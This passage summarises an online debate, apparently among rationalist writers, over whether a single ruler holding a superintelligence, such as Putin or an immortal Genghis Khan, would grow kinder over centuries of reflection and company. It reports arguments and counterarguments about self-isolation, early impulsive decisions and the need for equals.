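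The most practical objection is that Putin might never do the reflecting. People dislike changing their minds, and a ruler with a superintelligence could still ignore anything that made him look bad. Habryka answers that Putin values information and would have centuries to use it, so staying the same would take deliberate effort. But he grants that most futures in which Putin held power would be "much dumber" than the one in his essay. His argument is also about what Putin would want after reflecting, and people would at first have to live under Putin as he is now.

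### A thousand years of company

A writer who uses the name TsviBT gives a reason to expect improvement even without a plan to reflect. He conjectures that over very long periods, people's good tendencies have more lasting effects than their bad ones. He argues that nearly everyone wants to talk to other people, understand them and be understood. In his view, people can hate somebody they barely know, but their capacity to love and cooperate keeps growing as they learn more. TsviBT says that an immortal Genghis Khan might spend his first two centuries killing people, and asks what would happen after that.

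Ruthenis replied that a controller would not need to meet anyone unfamiliar, because he could fill a whole world with people who agreed with him. Ruthenis argued that a racist who spends all his time with racist friends does not gradually come to love everyone. TsviBT answered that after a thousand years among themselves, the racists would have no other races to look down on and would have become interested in mathematics or literature. They might then notice that the people they had locked away were interesting too.

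This is possible, but the locked-away people would have to wait a very long time, and it assumes that the ruler kept them alive. Ruthenis thinks the worst decisions would come early, from an ordinary person who was impulsive, careless and suddenly all-powerful. Such a person might order the AI to deal with the rest of humanity as casually as an official signs a form.

Another commenter objected that husbands and wives know each other extremely well and often divorce bitterly. TsviBT replied that he was talking about thousands or millions of years, and about a growing capacity for love rather than love itself. Both qualifications are reasonable, but they mean that no evidence about people who have lived so far can test the conjecture.

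Ruthenis offered some evidence from introspection. He said that he has an ideal of human flourishing, and that if a superintelligence offered to look for arguments against pursuing it, he would tell it to shut up. TsviBT thought that Ruthenis was mistaken about his own values and that a good AI could explain why. But Ruthenis, a thoughtful person with no power to protect, had already decided not to listen.

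TsviBT also says that people want the company of real equals, who have some authority over their own future. A controller who wanted such company would have to give other people some power that he could not simply take back. If he could still overrule them in everything, they would be his dependants, and he might never have the kind of friendship that is supposed to improve him.
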